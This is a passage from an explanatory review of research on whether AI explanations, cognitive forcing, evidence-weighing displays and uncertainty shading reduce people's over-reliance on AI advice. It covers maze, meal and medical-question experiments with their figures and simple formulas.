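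The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. For example, two of the studies gave people written reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld counted the reasons as verifiable in the study that succeeded, where people could interact with the AI, but not in the one that failed. They may be right, but the evidence would be stronger if people who didn't know the results had classified the explanations.

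Verifying an answer shows whether that answer is right, and verifying many of them can inform trust in the system. A doctor who has checked fifty of a system's answers knows roughly how often it is right. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on such a record extrinsic, and it doesn't require her to know how the system works. Fok and Weld therefore think it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful, though they accept that faithful explanations can teach people over time what a system can do and help developers find its faults.

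### When checking is worth the effort

Even when people can check an answer, they may decide not to. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as the result of a choice, which people may make without much thought. They can solve the problem, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and they weigh the effort of each against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of this account, checking is worthwhile if

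(1 − a) × q × V > cost of checking

where a is the AI's accuracy, q is the chance that checking an answer will expose and correct a mistake, and V is what correcting it is worth. If an explanation looks the same for right and wrong answers, or the user can't see the difference, the explanation does nothing to raise q.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as unaided people in pilot tests (83.5%). Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a line from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

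The paper doesn't give units for its estimates, but their size suggests they are differences in log-odds. If so, the table shows how much each change reduced a typical participant's odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. For example, dividing the odds by 5.7 would lower a person's acceptance rate for wrong suggestions from 50% to about 15%.

| Comparison | Odds divided by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
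| Line or no line, easy maze | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Line or no line, medium maze | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Line or no line, hard maze | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Line or written directions, hard maze | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent, hard maze | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce over-reliance on hard tasks but not on easy ones. The reduction on hard mazes is well supported, because they found it again in the experiment with bonuses. In an unplanned analysis, the line also made people more accurate on hard mazes, so they were not just rejecting more suggestions. The contrast with easy mazes is less certain, because the interval for those is so wide that the line may have helped just as much.

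The written directions are better evidence that the effort of checking matters. They described the AI's path in words ("left, up, right"), so they contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace each step themselves. People who saw the directions accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no explanation.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and checking always leads to the right exit, checking earns an average of 0.2 cents more per maze with a one-cent bonus and 10 cents more with a 50-cent bonus. With the one-cent bonus, someone who accepts a suggestion unchecked to save effort worth more than 0.2 cents is not necessarily trusting the AI too much.

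Another experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or accept fewer credits to see an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation drawn as a line on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions. This fits the account, but the stakes were small, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

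In the most extreme version, the line turned blue after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. But software that can mark where its path goes through a wall could also discard that path and look for another. Real systems usually can't mark their own mistakes so clearly.

The account did less well outside mazes. In two earlier preregistered studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, with the text behind the AI's answer highlighted. They saw no large effect and stopped both studies early. They suspect that even five paragraphs were too easy because people could skim for keywords, and many participants reported skimming. That is plausible, but the account becomes hard to test if researchers can explain any failure by saying the task was easier than they thought. Before studying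 reliance, they could avoid this problem by measuring how long people take to solve each problem and to check each explanation.

### Making people think first

Designers can also try to make people think harder about an explanation without changing it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal for a similar-tasting one that had little.

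A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right for 75% of the meals. Some interfaces showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others used cognitive forcing: people had to click to see the suggestion, decide on their own first, or wait 30 seconds.

The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the list omitted the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so people could have noticed the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

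| Ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but it undid less than half the damage from wrong suggestions. Every interface with an AI included explanations, so the experiment tested the effect of adding forcing to explanations and left open whether forcing would work as well without them.

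Forcing also had drawbacks. People found these interfaces more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least. At 30 seconds per case, a doctor with forty patients would spend 20 minutes waiting.

The benefits of forcing also depended partly on whether people enjoyed demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoyed it got the whole replacement right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, not a significant difference. But forcing made both groups much better at choosing which ingredient to remove.

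### Rejecting more or judging better

Forcing helped people when the AI was wrong but hardly changed their results overall, so it probably made them do worse when the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the meals, so the averages suggest that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient to remove about 72% of the time with an ordinary explanation and 67% with forcing.

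Any intervention that makes people more cautious can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. On yes-or-no questions,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × fall in over-reliance − a × rise in under-reliance

where a is again the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, over-reliance has to fall by more than four points for every point that under-reliance rises. An intervention that made people reject 10% more of all outputs, whether right or wrong, would lower accuracy by six points. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nine points. With an AI that is right half the time, as in many experiments, it would cost nothing. Researchers who use such an AI can therefore mistake general caution for good judgement.

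The meal experiment seems to show both better judgment and general caution. For the ingredient to remove, forcing lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points and of right advice by only about 5, so people probably did judge the AI's choice better. For the whole replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 30% to 26% and acceptance of right advice from about 46% to 41%, so people accepted less advice but were no better at telling when it was right. These estimates are rough, but they show why a fall in over-reliance does not establish that an intervention works. The mixed results in Raees and Papangelis's review may partly reflect how much caution each intervention produced and how accurate the AI was.

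### Evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes that AI systems give people evidence for and against each possible answer, often without recommending one. Most systems instead recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. Under Miller's proposal, a doctor who suspected melanoma could see which features of the mole supported her suspicion and which counted against it.

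One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence:

weight = ln(probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true / probability if it is false)

In an invented example, 60% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles have an irregular border. An irregular border therefore has a weight of ln(60/20), or about +1.1, in favour of melanoma. If 20% of melanomas and 50% of harmless moles are small, being small has a weight of ln(20/50), or about −0.9. The doctor sees that the two features nearly cancel out, which a label such as "benign" would not show.

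*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that used this method. Its users made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation. The gain in accuracy makes the result better evidence of improved judgement than a fall in over-reliance alone.

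Weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that people may prefer simple recommendations, but argues that the effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are high and people have time. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions at scale.

Showing people evidence for both sides helps them calibrate their trust only if the evidence is stronger for the correct answer. Arguments written by a language model can be equally convincing for right and wrong answers, so they may not help. Palod and colleagues' experiment was too small to show whether two-sided arguments help.

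### Showing where a language model is uncertain

A general warning about a system's limitations, like the one in Ventura and colleagues' experiment, does not show people which answers to check. Developers can instead show how uncertain a model is about each answer, or about parts of it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compares several ways of doing this.

Researchers gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with replies from the language model GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the replies. Another also saw a single uncertainty score for each reply. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the replies with words shaded red if the model had given them a low probability. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering.

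| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score per reply | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by about six points each, so it made people more willing to agree without helping them tell which answers were right. Perhaps they took the unshaded words as a sign that most of the answer was reliable. But a word's probability is a poor measure of whether a claim is true. A word in a true sentence may have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, and a model may assign a high probability to every word of a false sentence.

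Scores for each argument made people check less. People who saw the scores followed links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. But people with the diagram searched on 33.9% of questions when the reply was wrong and only 15.7% when it was right, so they may have skipped mainly the searches they didn't need.

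More checking might not have helped much. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got only half the questions right. Someone without medical training may find the right web page and still not know how to interpret it. The scores were also a weak guide, because language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select replies whose scores were accurate, so better scores might have led to better decisions.

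Two of the displays lowered people's average confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09 with a single score and 3.96 with a score for each argument. This may be an improvement, since about a third of their answers were wrong, but it didn't lead them to better answers.

### Why use an AI whose answers you can check?

If an explanation works only when people can verify the AI's answer, they may seem not to need the AI, because someone who can recognise the right answer could perhaps have found it alone.

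Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. For example, it is much quicker to follow a line drawn through a large maze than to find the way yourself. The same is true of many factual questions. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows the relevant sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds.

When checking is easy, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. Suppose its explanations let them recognise every right answer. They accept those answers and do the other 90% of the images themselves, so Avery's accuracy becomes

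0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

and Blake's becomes 55%. They would have to read nine useless suggestions for every good one, however, so this is only worthwhile if checking costs them almost nothing.

The objection is much stronger for tasks where checking an answer takes as much work as solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of an AI that estimates the calories in a meal and explains its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. To check the list, people have to estimate the calories in every ingredient, which is about as hard as estimating the whole meal. Fok and Weld think answers aren't easy to check in most of the tasks in this research, including medical diagnosis.

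To verify the label "benign" from a mole classifier, a family doctor has to examine the mole as carefully as she would without the classifier, or order a biopsy. Even if a saliency map shows that the classifier based the label on a bad reason, the label could still be right, and she would have to make the diagnosis herself to find out.

When she can't check a label, she has to rely on what she knows about the classifier's accuracy on similar moles. Fok and Weld argue that researchers should then judge her decision by what she could have known at the time, not by how the case turned out. By that standard, she can be right to follow a classifier much more accurate than she is, even when its label turns out to be wrong.
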